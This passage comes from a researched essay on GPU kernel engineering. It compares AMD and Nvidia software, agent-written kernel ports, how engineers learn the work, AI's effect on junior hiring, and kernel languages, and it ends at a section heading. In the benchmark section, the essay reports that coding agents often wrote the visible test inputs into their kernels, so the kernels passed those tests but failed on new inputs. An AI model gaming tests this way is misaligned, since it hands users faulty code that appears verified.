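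For a large buyer, paying the engineers was probably a smaller obstacle than finding them. As an illustration with assumed figures, suppose a bring-up takes 40 engineers nine months at $600,000 a year each, or $18 million in all, and chips cost $25,000 each. A company buying 10,000 chips would recover the $18 million from a discount of about 7%, while one buying 1,000 would need a discount of 72%. Even the large buyer would have to take 40 scarce engineers off other work and wait nine months, for a chip that may have a successor within a year or two. Buyers of Nvidia's chips could avoid most of this because Nvidia and other developers had already written and tested the software.

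Nvidia's lead had causes besides the shortage of engineers. The links between neighbouring Nvidia B200s carry 900 GB a second, against 538 for AMD's MI350X. Shan and colleagues say that Microsoft dropped AMD after the MI300X partly because of unreliable memory chips. Hiring more engineers would also have helped little if they had no chips to work on, and Shan and colleagues also write that AMD gives its developers less than a tenth of the stable test capacity that Nvidia's developers have.

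### AMD's software from 2024 to 2026

In its first study of AMD's software, published in December 2024, SemiAnalysis gave AMD a 0% chance of closing the gap with Nvidia. Shan and colleagues later described the software of that time as broken. For many months SemiAnalysis reported more bugs than anyone else, and dozens of AMD engineers sorted through its reports.

By July 2026 they gave AMD "a great chance of success", provided it fixed production problems with its new racks and gave its developers enough stable machines. They cite a greater sense of urgency at AMD, and think that its open-source compiler and kernels suit coding agents, which also help it offset Nvidia's larger engineering staff. Within 30 days, fixes to AMD's software made one large model respond up to 18 times as fast. But combining several optimisations across many machines still often failed.

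Engineers will have to redo some of the work for AMD's next accelerator, the MI455X, because its instruction set is completely different from the MI355X's. The new chip runs threads in groups of 32 and has a unit for loading tiles that is almost identical to Nvidia's. These changes should make Nvidia-style kernels easier to adapt but AMD's older kernels harder to reuse. Shan and colleagues also report that most of AMD's best engineers work in Shanghai, so the main American alternative to Nvidia's GPUs depends heavily on experts in China.

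Meta's results show how far a well-staffed customer could get with AMD's chips. Across ten production models, with equal numbers of chips and equal batch sizes, AMD's MI350X averaged 101% of the training speed of Nvidia's B200, with individual models ranging from 82% to 130%. Besides porting the code, Meta changed models and training settings to use AMD's larger memory. On one model, these changes and better kernels together gave 1.5 times the speed of a direct port.

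AMD's chips used a third more power to match Nvidia's, because Meta runs its MI350Xs at 1,000 watts and its B200s at 750 instead of the more usual 1,000. Even so, matrix multiplications took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long on the AMD chips. The comparison also used recommendation models, which differ from language models. Meta has trained some language models on more than 2,000 MI350Xs, but Zhang and colleagues have not yet published detailed results for language models.

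The paper doesn't report how many people worked on the project or how long it took. It has 58 authors, 12 of them from AMD, which suggests a large effort, though an author list is a poor measure of labour. Two of the AMD authors, Ryan Swann and Muhammad Osama, also worked on HipKittens.

### TPUs, Trainium and Ascend

Google designs the TPU together with its compiler, XLA, and has used both for its own models for years. Most users therefore never write a TPU kernel. When XLA's code is too slow, specialists can write kernels in a language called Pallas. Large customers still need these specialists, and Anthropic has advertised for a TPU kernel engineer. Companies whose models are in PyTorch also have to deal with an extra software layer, because TPU software was first developed around other frameworks.

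Amazon's Trainium chip has a compiler called Neuron and a kernel language called NKI. Anthropic, its best-known user, said in 2024 that its engineers were writing low-level kernels for the chip and contributing to Amazon's software. Amazon has also saved itself the work of maintaining its own copy of NIXL, a library for moving data between machines. Shan and colleagues say that Nvidia's developers had already accepted Trainium code into the shared version while AMD was still maintaining a separate copy. AMD's code was added only in June 2026, after SemiAnalysis encouraged AMD to submit it.

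Chinese developers have a stronger reason to adopt Huawei's Ascend chips, because export controls limit what they can buy from Nvidia. But the *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run on Ascend, even with help from engineers Huawei had sent, and had gone back to Nvidia's chips for training. DeepSeek's engineers had written some of the best public kernels for Nvidia's hardware, so general skill was not enough. The report relied on unnamed sources, and the chips or the connections between them may have been as much to blame as the software.

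### Anthropic's three-day bring-up

In November 2026, according to Downing, Anthropic claimed in material for investors in its planned stock-market listing that an agent, Claude Mythos Preview, had done most of the work of getting one model running on AMD's MI355X chip in about three days. The company said that Claude had ported or written almost all the kernels autonomously, and that the same work would otherwise have taken dozens of engineers six to twelve months. By those figures, the work was 60 to 120 times as fast in calendar time.

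The claim covers only prompt processing, the stage in which a language model takes in the whole prompt at once. This stage is mostly arithmetic, while generating the answer token by token depends more on memory speed. Anthropic reported no results for generation or for training, which needs backward kernels (where Hu and colleagues found AMD's software weakest) and frequent communication between chips. It called the performance "useful" without defining the word. Nobody outside the company has checked the result, and Anthropic supplied both the three-day figure and the estimate for human engineers.

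Anthropic also had commercial reasons to publicise this. SVDaily's *Anthropic to Deploy 2 Gigawatts of AMD GPUs* (2026) reports that AMD had committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic as part of a deal for AMD's chips. It also reports that Anthropic was already using MI355Xs in July, so Claude may have been able to draw on earlier work.

Shan and colleagues provide some supporting evidence. They recount that Tom Brown, who runs computing at Anthropic, described using Claude over a weekend to bring up the company's internal serving software on AMD hardware. This may be the same event, and the account also comes from Anthropic, so it isn't independent confirmation. It is better evidence that agents can port kernels than that they can do the other steps in Meta's bring-up. It doesn't cover numerical differences or faults that appear only after weeks on thousands of chips.

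### How agents perform on AMD hardware in tests

Public benchmarks measure the step of writing kernels, but they don't test Anthropic's claim. In *AgentKernelArena* (2026), Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues, all at AMD, gave commercial coding agents 196 tasks on the MI300X. The agents could compile, test and time their code for up to an hour per task. Each kernel then ran on eight inputs that the agent had not seen, such as matrices with prime-number sizes. The last column below counts only inputs that the original code could handle and gives the range across eight combinations of agent and model.

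| Task | Number of tasks | Best average speedup | Correct on new inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Improve a HIP kernel | 24 | 6.69 times | 93.6–100% |
| Improve a Triton kernel | 148 | 2.13 times | 90.9–99.4% |
| Write a HIP kernel from PyTorch code | 24 | 6.89 times | 59.7–90.3% |

The agents did worst on new inputs when they wrote kernels from scratch, often because they had written the input sizes from the visible tests into the code. The earlier hypothetical kernel that failed on rows of 4,100 numbers had the same kind of fault. For most of these agents, nearly every kernel passed the visible tests, so a company that relied on those tests would have accepted the faulty kernels.

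The large speedups were measured against weak baselines. AI had generated the original HIP kernels and people had reviewed them, while the PyTorch code ran in PyTorch's slow default mode. Most of the Triton kernels came from vLLM. The best geometric mean speedup on the Triton tasks was 1.31 times, an average that gives less weight to a few huge gains.

GEAK, AMD's kernel agent, runs several sub-agents in parallel and selects the best change. In August 2025 an early version got 19 of 30 kernels right and averaged 0.92 times the speed of expert code, according to Downing. In July 2026 Younesian and colleagues tested a newer version on 44 tasks. It made HIP kernels 9.04 times as fast on average, compared with 6.08 times for Claude Code using the same model. On four tasks inside full software projects, which are closer to real work, the speedup was 1.20 times. AMD built both the agent and the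 test, but the code is public, so other people can run the test.

### More chips, with fewer people who know each one

Agents have probably begun to widen the choice of chips. If a bring-up took five people three months instead of 40 people nine months, many more companies could consider a second supplier. Meta already uses agents to fix translated code that fails to compile and to write substitutes for missing libraries. Zhang and colleagues say researchers can now run fast code on AMD's chips "without mastering low-level hardware nuances".

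But Meta's kernel agents depend on what its experts learned. They measure a kernel, match its bottleneck to a rule in a written library and apply the fix. In one attention kernel, an agent identified the shared-counter problem described earlier and rewrote the code, which cut the running time from 32 to 14 milliseconds. Across dozens of kernels, the agents succeeded more than 80% of the time. A similar rule made kernels about ten times as fast on Meta's own chip, MTIA, so one expert's discovery can help on several kinds of hardware.

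This is some evidence against the premise that the experts' knowledge is tacit, since Meta wrote part of it down. It isn't clear how much the rules contributed, because Zhang and colleagues report no comparison with and without them, and Together's agents did worse with expert strategies. Someone also had to discover why the counters were slow. A new chip will have other peculiarities, which an agent may or may not find without help.

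When 40 engineers bring up a chip, 40 people also come to know it and can look for faults in it later. If an agent does the work, only the few people who supervised it are left to do this, and they may not have read the kernels. No company has published how many experts it has for each kind of chip, so it's unclear whether the number is falling. The MI455X could show the trend, because AMD's engineers will have to learn its instruction set or let agents do so for them.

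Buyers could also end up with more chip suppliers but fewer independent groups writing the software. AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026) announced that AMD and Anthropic would use Claude to speed up AMD's software development, and that AMD would adopt the model widely across its engineering teams. Anthropic also uses Claude models to write its own code.

A second kind of chip can help check the first. When Meta trains a model on both vendors' hardware and the losses diverge, its engineers know that at least one version of the software is wrong. The check works best when different people wrote the two versions. If one agent wrote both and misunderstood the operation the same way both times, the two chips would produce the same wrong answer.

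## How people learn this work, and what agents change

Many of the people who built AI's low-level software first learned this kind of programming in video games, scientific computing or compiler research, where they spent years making programs run faster.

### Where the first experts came from

Game programmers had to draw each frame in a fraction of a second on cheap hardware. Drawing a wall in correct perspective requires division, which was slow on the processors of the time. Michael Abrash, who worked on the 1996 game *Quake*, did one division for every 16 pixels and arranged his assembly code so that the processor drew pixels while the next division was running. The H100 kernel described earlier overlaps its loads with arithmetic in much the same way. Ian Buck came from graphics research. As a doctoral student at Stanford, he developed Brook, a language for running general calculations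 on graphics chips, and he then led the work on CUDA at Nvidia.

Scientific supercomputing taught people to fit large calculations to a machine's memory. Kazushige Goto, who worked at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote the inner loops of his matrix multiplication library by hand in assembly. Other programmers had mostly arranged their data to suit the processor's smallest and fastest cache. Goto got better results by planning around the larger L2 cache and the table the processor uses to look up memory addresses. Supercomputing also taught people to move data between machines. Sylvain Jeaugey worked on communication software for supercomputers at the French company Bull before becoming NCCL's technical lead.

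Deep learning then produced its own experts, because researchers needed kernels that did not exist. Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student at the University of Toronto, wrote his own CUDA code for convolutions, the main operation in image recognition at the time. He used it to train AlexNet, the model that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, which he had to split across two gaming GPUs because it didn't fit on one. Scott Gray, at the start-up Nervana Systems, went a level lower and wrote an assembler for Nvidia's chips so that he could choose the registers and the timing of instructions himself. He later joined OpenAI.

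Compiler researchers practice writing software that has to generate correct code for programs they have never seen, whereas kernel writers practice making one program fast. Philippe Tillet developed Triton as a doctoral student at Harvard University and took it to OpenAI.

Other people learned at chip companies. Bryan Catanzaro started Nvidia's cuDNN as a small project in the company's research group, and it became a product in 2014. Engineers on such a team can ask the chip's designers why an instruction is slow, and can test new hardware months before customers get it.

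AI companies have depended on other fields to train people for them. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (2026), Hume says he left deep learning out of the hiring test he designed for performance engineers at Anthropic because most such engineers hadn't worked on it yet. If game studios and scientific laboratories also gave their low-level work to agents, the supply of these engineers could shrink even if AI companies trained as many beginners as before.

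### What a beginner can study now

The standard textbook is *Programming Massively Parallel Processors* by David Kirk, formerly Nvidia's chief scientist, and Wen-mei Hwu of the University of Illinois. It grew out of a course they taught there. Students on the Illinois course start by adding two vectors, then write tiled matrix multiplication, convolution and sums over long lists, and finish with a project to speed up part of a neural network. Someone who has done these exercises can write roughly the tiled kernel that the H100 worklog started from. They would need newer material, such as the worklog itself, for most of the later steps.

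Stanford's course *Language Modeling from Scratch* covers more of the stack. In one assignment, students profile a model, write FlashAttention in Triton and write code that trains a model across several GPUs. Its 2025 rules allowed students to ask an AI about concepts or programming details but not to have it solve the assignments.

GPU MODE began in 2024 as a reading group for Kirk and Hwu's book. Its Discord server had tens of thousands of members by 2025, though most members of such a server only read or watch. Members can listen to recorded lectures by people who wrote the software, ask them questions and enter contests on chips they could not afford. According to the abstract MLSys published for Mark Saroufim's talk, the community's feedback also helped make tests of AI-written kernels more robust.

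Two free online books cover large-scale training. *How To Scale Your Model* has exercises that teach readers to calculate, before renting any chips, whether arithmetic or communication will limit a given model on a given number of them. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, from Hugging Face, draws on more than 4,000 experiments with up to 512 GPUs and helps readers choose a sensible way to split a model.

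Few readers could repeat those experiments. At an assumed price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, 100 hours on one H100 cost $250, which a student might be able to pay, but a single day on 512 of them costs about $31,000. Many of the problems also rarely show up on small machines. If each chip develops a fault once in five years, someone with eight chips will see a fault about every seven or eight months, while an engineer with 10,000 chips will see five or six a day. Faults like these, and cases where thousands of chips get different results for the same sum, are hard to learn about outside a company that runs a large cluster, so beginners have to get hired before they can master this part of the work.

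### A hiring test that agents could pass

In November 2023, Anthropic needed more performance engineers than it could find through ordinary interviews, so Hume spent two weeks designing a take-home test. Candidates got a simulated accelerator, similar to a TPU, and a program that ran on it one step at a time. They had four hours to make the program as fast as they could by spreading the work over several cores and then over the units inside each core. The first version of the test also contained a bug they had to find. They could use AI.

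About 1,000 people took the test over the next year and a half, and it helped Anthropic hire most of its performance engineering team. One early candidate who scored far above the rest began optimising kernels as soon as he started work. He also worked around a compiler bug that was holding up a launch. The compiler calculated positions in a table using 32-bit numbers, which overflow if the table is large enough. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from an undergraduate degree with little on their CVs, and the test let them show their skill without work experience.

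Hume writes that by May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have done better by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all of the candidates within the four hours. Hume identified where Opus 4 began to struggle with the problem and started a second version from that point. He dropped the multi-core warm-up because Claude had already solved it.

Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark of the second version in under an hour. It then stopped because it wrongly believed, as most people did, that memory bandwidth made any further gain impossible. When Hume told it what speed was achievable, it found the trick. After two hours, its score equalled the best any person had achieved in that time, and that person had relied heavily on Claude Opus 4.

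Hume rejected a ban on AI, partly because it would be hard to enforce. He based his first replacement on one of his own harder kernel problems, but Opus 4.5 solved that too, probably because many engineers had written about similar problems. He settled on puzzles that use a tiny and very strange instruction set. He says early scores match the quality of candidates' past work, but he regrets that the test no longer resembles the job.

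On a version of the test that Anthropic published, Opus 4.5 needed 1,487 clock cycles after 11.5 hours, compared with about 1,790 for the best human result in two hours. But as of January 2026, the fastest human solution without a time limit was still substantially better than anything Claude had produced, according to Hume. Newer models may have caught up.

The new test can still identify talented beginners, so agents haven't ended this way of entering the field. The job itself has changed more. Hume says that performance engineers now mostly debug difficult problems, design systems, work out how to check that those systems are correct, and simplify Claude's code. His first hires could start with kernels and learn those skills along the way.

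### Fewer beginners among new hires

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that juniors have made up a smaller share of the company's technical hires as agents have taken on more work. Since early 2025, juniors have fallen from 27% to 9% of new technical hires, and from 21% to 14% of all technical staff, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the data are the company's own. Anthropic published the figures on October 16, 2026, ten days before it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) for a stock-market listing.

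The number of technical juniors at Anthropic has probably tripled, even though their share has fallen. For every 100 people Anthropic employed at the end of 2024, it had more than 500 by September 2026, according to Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Technical staff recently fell from 61% to 56% of the company within a year. If they were also 61% of the company at the end of 2024, those first 100 people included about 13 technical juniors, and the 500 include about 39.

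Recent hiring is less encouraging. NDTV reports that overall technical hiring grew but not by how much, and it would have had to triple for the number of new juniors to stay the same. Junior job ads have fallen especially sharply since December 2025. In an April survey, roughly one in three managers in machine learning reported that AI had reduced their hiring, as did one in five in software engineering.

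Other causes may have contributed, such as Anthropic's fame, which can attract experienced people who would have turned the company down in 2024. But Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that people inside Anthropic were talking about needing fewer juniors in January 2026, when teams were relying on Claude to write code and find bugs. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, co-founder Jack Clark said the company now hires more people with long experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before".

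These figures don't separate kernel engineers from other technical staff. But they make it less likely that Anthropic lowered the bottom of its GPU salary range to hire less experienced people, because its technical hiring as a whole was shifting toward more experienced people.

The effect on the supply of experts would come later. OpenAI's accelerator job, for example, requires three years of experience, so anyone who doesn't get a first job in 2026 won't qualify for a job like it in 2029. A company can avoid the cost of training beginners by hiring people trained elsewhere, but this stops working if every company does it.

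The beginners who do get hired will also do different work. Financial Express reports that by August, agents at Anthropic were working about six hours for every hour worked by the people directing them, and 19 hours in the research teams. Rai writes that Anthropic said in an amended version of its filing that its engineers now spend more time directing and reviewing Claude's work and less time writing code.

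### What people learn when an AI helps

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people learn less when an AI helps them. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least weekly and had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio, one of which was to write a timer that prints every second while other functions run. Half of them, chosen at random, had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and would write the full solution if asked. Afterwards everyone took a 14-question quiz without AI on debugging, reading code and the ideas behind the library.

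The group with AI scored 50% on average, and the group without it scored 67% (InfoQ, 2026). The gap was about three-quarters of a standard deviation, so if scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the group without AI would outscore a random person from the group with it about 70% of the time. The group with AI finished about two minutes faster, a difference that could have been chance, although four people without AI ran out of time on the second task and nobody with it did.

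The gap was largest on debugging questions. People without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how the library fails. Hume also puts debugging first when he describes what performance engineers now do.

Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted people in the AI group by how they had used it:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
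| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a little at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors, again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

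The people who asked AI only about concepts learned about as much as those without AI. But these groups were tiny, and although the experiment randomly assigned people to work with or without AI, those with AI chose how to use it. The ones who asked about concepts may have been better learners to begin with.

Of the 52 participants, 29 had been coding for at least seven years, though InfoQ calls the group mostly junior, and the gap appeared at every level of experience. Participants were paid a flat fee and told to finish as fast as possible, which gave them little reason to stop and study. Shen and Tamkin didn't test coding agents, but they expect the loss to be greater with them, because typing a question to a chat assistant at least forces people to think about the problem. In one of their early trials, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and in the next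 about 25% did so despite stricter warnings. A company that wanted its juniors to practise by hand might have the same trouble.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several experiments on other subjects, and their results conflict. Contractor and Reyes gave some of their 211 participants access to an assistant, and those participants scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on later tests taken without it. Most of the gain remained a week later. Another set of trials, with 1,222 people, found a loss of about 0.42 standard deviations. In both, people who asked for explanations or hints did better afterwards than those who asked for finished text or solutions. That agrees with Shen and Tamkin's table, though people chose how to use the AI in these trials too.

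Surveys suggest that programmers' daily practice has changed in a similar way. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers reported that with AI they search documentation much less, step through code with a debugger less and talk problems over with colleagues less. They reported finding and fixing bugs about as often as before. So they now do less of the investigation that used to teach them why the bugs occurred.

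Beginners also ask their colleagues fewer questions. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) draws on 13 accounts by junior developers, and in 12 of them the developers no longer ask senior colleagues how to implement something. They still ask about project conventions and design. An engineer at Anthropic said, "More junior people don't come to me with questions as often." Tri Dao and his colleagues asked implementation questions when an Nvidia engineer explained his attention code to them. Today they could ask an agent and might well get a good answer, but only about things that somebody has written down or that the agent can measure.

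### Whether newcomers can start with harder work

In a more hopeful view, agents do the tedious early steps and newcomers begin with problems that used to take years to reach. Engineers surveyed by Anthropic in 2025 said AI let them succeed at tasks outside their usual expertise, though many also worried about losing their deeper skills (Shibu, 2025, *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*). *ChatGPT* (2026), a study of people changing unfamiliar code, suggests that people with a medium understanding of a system can finish tasks with AI that similar people fail without it. In that study, building a thorough understanding first mattered as much as using AI.

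A learner can also ask an agent for things few teachers have time to give. The agent can write a debugger for an unusual machine in a few minutes or explain the same line of PTX five ways. One junior developer in *Verification-Conditioned Use* describes AI as "a tutor that's there for you", although most of the group thought they learned less deeply this way.

The most direct evidence comes from kernel contests, and it is mixed. Novices using agents have placed near the top, which was almost impossible before. But the fifth-placed entry in the QR contest, by someone new to that problem, failed about a third of the further tests. The entrant had reached harder work sooner but could not tell that the result was wrong. The winning kernel also had faults, so the problem was not limited to beginners.

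*Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes a similar case outside AI development. One developer used AI to build a project with tools he didn't know, and could check what the program did but not its code. The other 19 people interviewed said they try to understand unfamiliar work before delegating it, and 15 of them do so by asking an AI to explain it. People may describe their habits more favourably than a screen recording would show. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, half of the people in the table had the AI do most of the writing or fixing.

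If the hopeful view is right, people who learned kernel work with agents should be able to find the fault in a broken kernel without AI about as often as people who learned by hand. The experiments so far are far from testing this. Shen and Tamkin tested people on a Python library within the hour, while a kernel engineer takes years to train. *Agents That Teach* (2026) proposes building some of the lost learning back into coding agents, so that a developer learns something each time an agent solves a problem. Such a tool would slow people down a little, and a junior engineer with a deadline could be tempted to switch it off.

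## Whether newer kernel languages widen or narrow the group

Stanford's students can write FlashAttention in Triton without learning everything the Illinois students have to learn for CUDA, because Triton's compiler handles some of the work that CUDA programmers do themselves. Languages like Triton let more people write kernels. Whether they produce more low-level experts depends on what those people still have to know and on who can write the compiler.

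### The same softmax in CUDA and in Triton

Every output of softmax, the step in attention that turns scores into weights, depends on the largest score in its row and the sum of the row's exponentials. Threads that share a row therefore have to exchange data.

In CUDA, the programmer describes what a single thread does. maharshi's *Learning CUDA by optimizing softmax* works through several versions of softmax on a small graphics card, using 1,024 rows of 32,768 numbers. The first version gave each row to one thread and took 124 milliseconds, compared with 7.2 for PyTorch.

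A faster version assigns 1,024 threads to each row. Each thread takes every 1,024th number, so that neighbouring threads read neighbouring addresses and the chip can combine their reads. Each thread finds a maximum and a partial sum, and the threads combine these in pairs through shared memory.

Suppose four groups of threads have partial sums of 5, 2, 4 and 9. In the first round, the first group adds the third's sum to its own and gets 9, while the second adds the fourth's and gets 11. In the next round, the first group adds 9 and 11 to get 20. If it starts that round too early, it reads the second group's old value of 2 and gets a total of 11 instead of 20, which makes every weight in the row about 1.8 times its correct value. The programmer prevents this with a barrier, an instruction that makes all the threads wait for each other. Without the barrier, the kernel might still pass most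 tests, because the error depends on timing.

This version took 6.6 milliseconds. The last one took 5.2 because threads in the same group of 32 (a warp) passed numbers directly between their registers. NVIDIA recommends this as more efficient than using shared memory.

In Triton, the programmer describes what happens to a whole block of numbers. These lines do the main work for one row:

```
cols = tl.arange(0, 1024)
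valid = cols < width
row = tl.load(src + cols, mask=valid, other=float("-inf"))
e = tl.exp(row - tl.max(row, axis=0))
tl.store(dst + cols, e / tl.sum(e, axis=0), mask=valid)
```

The code contains no threads, shared memory or barriers, but it needs a mask because Triton's blocks must have a power-of-two number of elements. A row of 781 numbers needs a block of 1,024, and the mask stops the kernel from reading past the end of the row. The kernel sets the 243 spare places to minus infinity, so they add nothing to the total, because *e* to the power of minus infinity is 0.

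A beginner might fill the spare places with 0 instead. If all 781 numbers in the row were also 0, the total would be 1,024 instead of 781, and every weight would be 24% too low. A test on rows of 1,024 numbers would not reveal the mistake. Triton rules out the timing error in the CUDA version, but its users can still handle the end of a row incorrectly.

When it released Triton in 2021, OpenAI set out which decisions the compiler takes over. In more detail, the division looks like this:

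| Decision | In CUDA | In Triton |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which thread handles which number | Programmer | Compiler |
| How to combine neighbouring memory reads | Programmer | Compiler |
| What to keep in shared memory | Programmer | Compiler |
| Where threads wait for each other | Programmer | Compiler |
| How to divide the work among cores | Programmer | Programmer |
| Block size and number of warps | Programmer | Programmer, or an automatic search |

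Triton's compiler works with operations on whole blocks, so it can determine which data a block multiplication needs and when the program last uses them. This lets it reserve shared memory and insert the barriers itself. But someone who wants a fast Triton kernel still has to know something about the chip. In Triton's official *Fused Softmax* tutorial, readers choose the number of warps and work out how many copies of the kernel fit on a core, given the registers and shared memory each copy uses.

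### From Helion down to PTX

*CAKE* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sorts most of the current languages by how much of the hardware they expose. The table below adds Google's Pallas and Stanford's ThunderKittens, and runs roughly from the languages that expose the least to those that expose the most. The order of neighbouring rows is debatable.

| Language | Main developer | What the programmer controls |
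| --- | --- | --- |
| Helion | Meta | How the calculation divides into tiles; a search picks their sizes |
| Triton | OpenAI | Block sizes, memory addresses and masks |
| cuTile | Nvidia | Much the same, but with tiles loaded by position instead of address |
| Pallas | Google | Which block of each array a step needs; the compiler can schedule the copying |
| TileLang | Academic researchers | Tiles, and which of them go in shared memory or registers |
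| Gluon | Triton's developers | Layouts, memory movement and waiting |
| ThunderKittens | Stanford University | Tiles sized for the tensor cores, inside ordinary CUDA code |
| CuTe DSL | Nvidia | Which thread holds which number, copies and barriers |
| CUDA with PTX | Nvidia | Nearly everything down to single instructions |

Layouts are the hardest part of CuTe DSL for many newcomers. A layout is a rule for where each number goes. For eight numbers and two threads, one layout gives the first four numbers to thread 0 and the rest to thread 1, while another alternates between the threads. The programmer has to pick layouts that suit both the memory system and the tensor cores, and combine them correctly when data move from one to the other.

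Several lower-level languages appeared after Triton because new chips had features that Triton's users could not fully control. On the H100, the fastest matrix kernels split their threads into producers and consumers, as in the worklog described earlier. A Triton program describes the whole block and has no standard way to give some threads a different job, so the compiler has to find a good split. Ye and colleagues say that tile languages also keep programmers from choosing barriers and memory levels, which are among the choices that make expert kernels fast.

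For softmax on very long rows, Triton code can read more from main memory than code written in CuTe DSL, a lower-level language. A row of 131,072 32-bit numbers takes up 512 KB, twice the on-chip memory of an H100 core. The H100 introduced clusters, in which neighbouring cores can read and write each other's shared memory. In *Getting Memory-bound Kernels to Speed-of-Light*, Guo, Zadouri and Dao used CuTe DSL to spread each row over four cores, at 128 KB each, so the kernel read the row from main memory only once. The Triton code that `torch.compile` generated read it twice, first to find the maximum and the total and then to compute the weights.

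The generated kernel read the data twice and wrote it once, instead of reading and writing it once each, so it moved 1.5 times as much data. It processed about 2.0 TB a second, while the CuTe DSL kernel processed 3.0, which is 90% of what the H100's memory can deliver. An expert might have written better Triton than the compiler did. But Guo and colleagues also had to go outside CuTe DSL, inserting two PTX instructions by hand to reach the other cores' memory.

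ThunderKittens, a kernel language from Stanford's Hazy Research group, came from similar frustrations. The group's 2024 post *ThunderKittens* points out that tensor cores supply 94% of an H100's computing power, so a kernel that doesn't use them can reach at most 6%. Some of the group's kernels were faster than any version it could write in Triton. The group embedded ThunderKittens in CUDA so that users could write plain CUDA whenever they needed a new feature of the chip.

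Triton's developers responded with Gluon, which reuses Triton's compiler but gives programmers control of layouts and memory movement. This makes it easier for Triton users to learn the lower level piece by piece. Other people can extend Triton too, as Shah and the two Meta engineers did for their attention kernel.

### More authors on top

The best argument that these languages widen the group is that people who could never have written a competitive CUDA kernel can write a useful one in them. *OpenAI launches Triton, a programming language for building neural networks* (AI Business, 2021) quotes Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, as saying that researchers there with no GPU experience were writing "screaming-fast GPU code" in Triton. Brockman was promoting his company's product, and he gave no numbers. Hazy Research reports that AI researchers could write ThunderKittens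 code after a two-hour session on CUDA, but doesn't say how good the code was.

Nobody seems to have recorded how many people write kernels in Triton or what they did before. The contributor totals given earlier rose quickly for both kernels and compilers between 2023 and 2025, which is consistent with easier languages bringing people in, but the money flowing into AI would have attracted many of them anyway.

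The savings in code are easier to see. OpenAI's matrix multiplication in Triton took about 25 lines and reached peak performance on the chips of 2021. The softmax in Triton's tutorial is about as short. It runs 24% faster than PyTorch's on rows of 8,192 numbers, but 31% slower on rows of 256. PyTorch's version also accepts tables of any shape, while the tutorial's version only works on rows that fit in a core's fast memory.

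*From hand-tuned to generated* (2026), by the software company Red Hat, gives a broader view of what a beginner's kernel can do. Red Hat took two kernels from Triton's tutorials, matrix multiplication and layer normalisation (which rescales each row), and adapted the first into a third that also adds a bias and applies an activation function. It chose tutorial code because most engineers start there. It then compared the three kernels with `torch.compile`, Helion and two AI kernel generators on four GPUs from two vendors, which it didn't name.

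Of 852 combinations of method, operation and size, 850 gave results correct to within about 1%. Both failures were Helion kernels on very small matrices. So a beginner who starts from the tutorials can expect a correct kernel for common operations, though the benchmark covered only three operations and did not include attention or backward passes.

The tutorial kernels were rarely the fastest. In matrix multiplication, `torch.compile` and Helion matched or beat them on all four GPUs, while the AI generators were usually 20–50% slower than those two. For layer normalisation on one data-centre GPU, Helion was about 60% faster than the tutorial kernel. Red Hat recommends starting with `torch.compile` and writing Triton by hand only for maximum control or for kernels the compilers can't express. For these common operations, a beginner gained little by learning Triton, since one line of PyTorch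 did as well or better. Learning Triton is mainly useful for unusual operations, which have no tutorial to copy.

### Fewer people underneath

Someone who knows only a high-level language has few options when a kernel written in it performs badly. On one of the consumer GPUs Red Hat tested, a fused kernel written in Helion, a high-level language, reached 27 teraflops, while the other methods all exceeded 150. Red Hat suspected that Helion had chosen a poor configuration for that chip, but did not find the cause.

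Helion turns the program into many Triton variants and times them. On an Nvidia chip, the chosen variant then goes through Triton's compiler and `ptxas`. A fault can arise at any of these steps, so finding it could take knowledge of several languages. Similarly, the change to fused instructions surprised Triton users because their results depended on a compiler choice they hadn't known about.

Far fewer people work on the compilers than use the languages. Triton had only 233 contributors in 2025. Each kind of chip also needs its own backend, the part of the compiler that generates code for it. SemiAnalysis' *Triton* notes that Nvidia, AMD and other vendors maintain these backends. A Triton kernel that runs on both Nvidia's and AMD's chips therefore relies on compiler engineers at both companies, and its author probably couldn't do either group's work.

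*Do AI Agents Make ML Compilers Obsolete?* compares this to the arrival of Fortran in 1957. Assembly programmers objected that its code was slower (about 20%, according to the essay), but programs took much less time to write, and most users never needed assembly again. The experts moved on to harder problems. The essay is a newsletter writer's opinion, but the history is a fair reason to doubt that hiding details is harmful by itself. Few programmers can write a C compiler, and people have managed to build other software for decades despite that.

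A new Nvidia generation arrives every year or two with new instructions, so engineers have to redesign part of each compiler while the previous version is still fairly new. The newer kernel languages let more people write kernels, but a much smaller group does the compiler work. The compiler group matters more for the safety argument because an error in a compiler can reach every kernel it translates. The newer low-level languages help somewhat, since people who use Gluon or CuTe DSL learn much of what a compiler engineer needs to know about the chip.

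### When agents write the kernels

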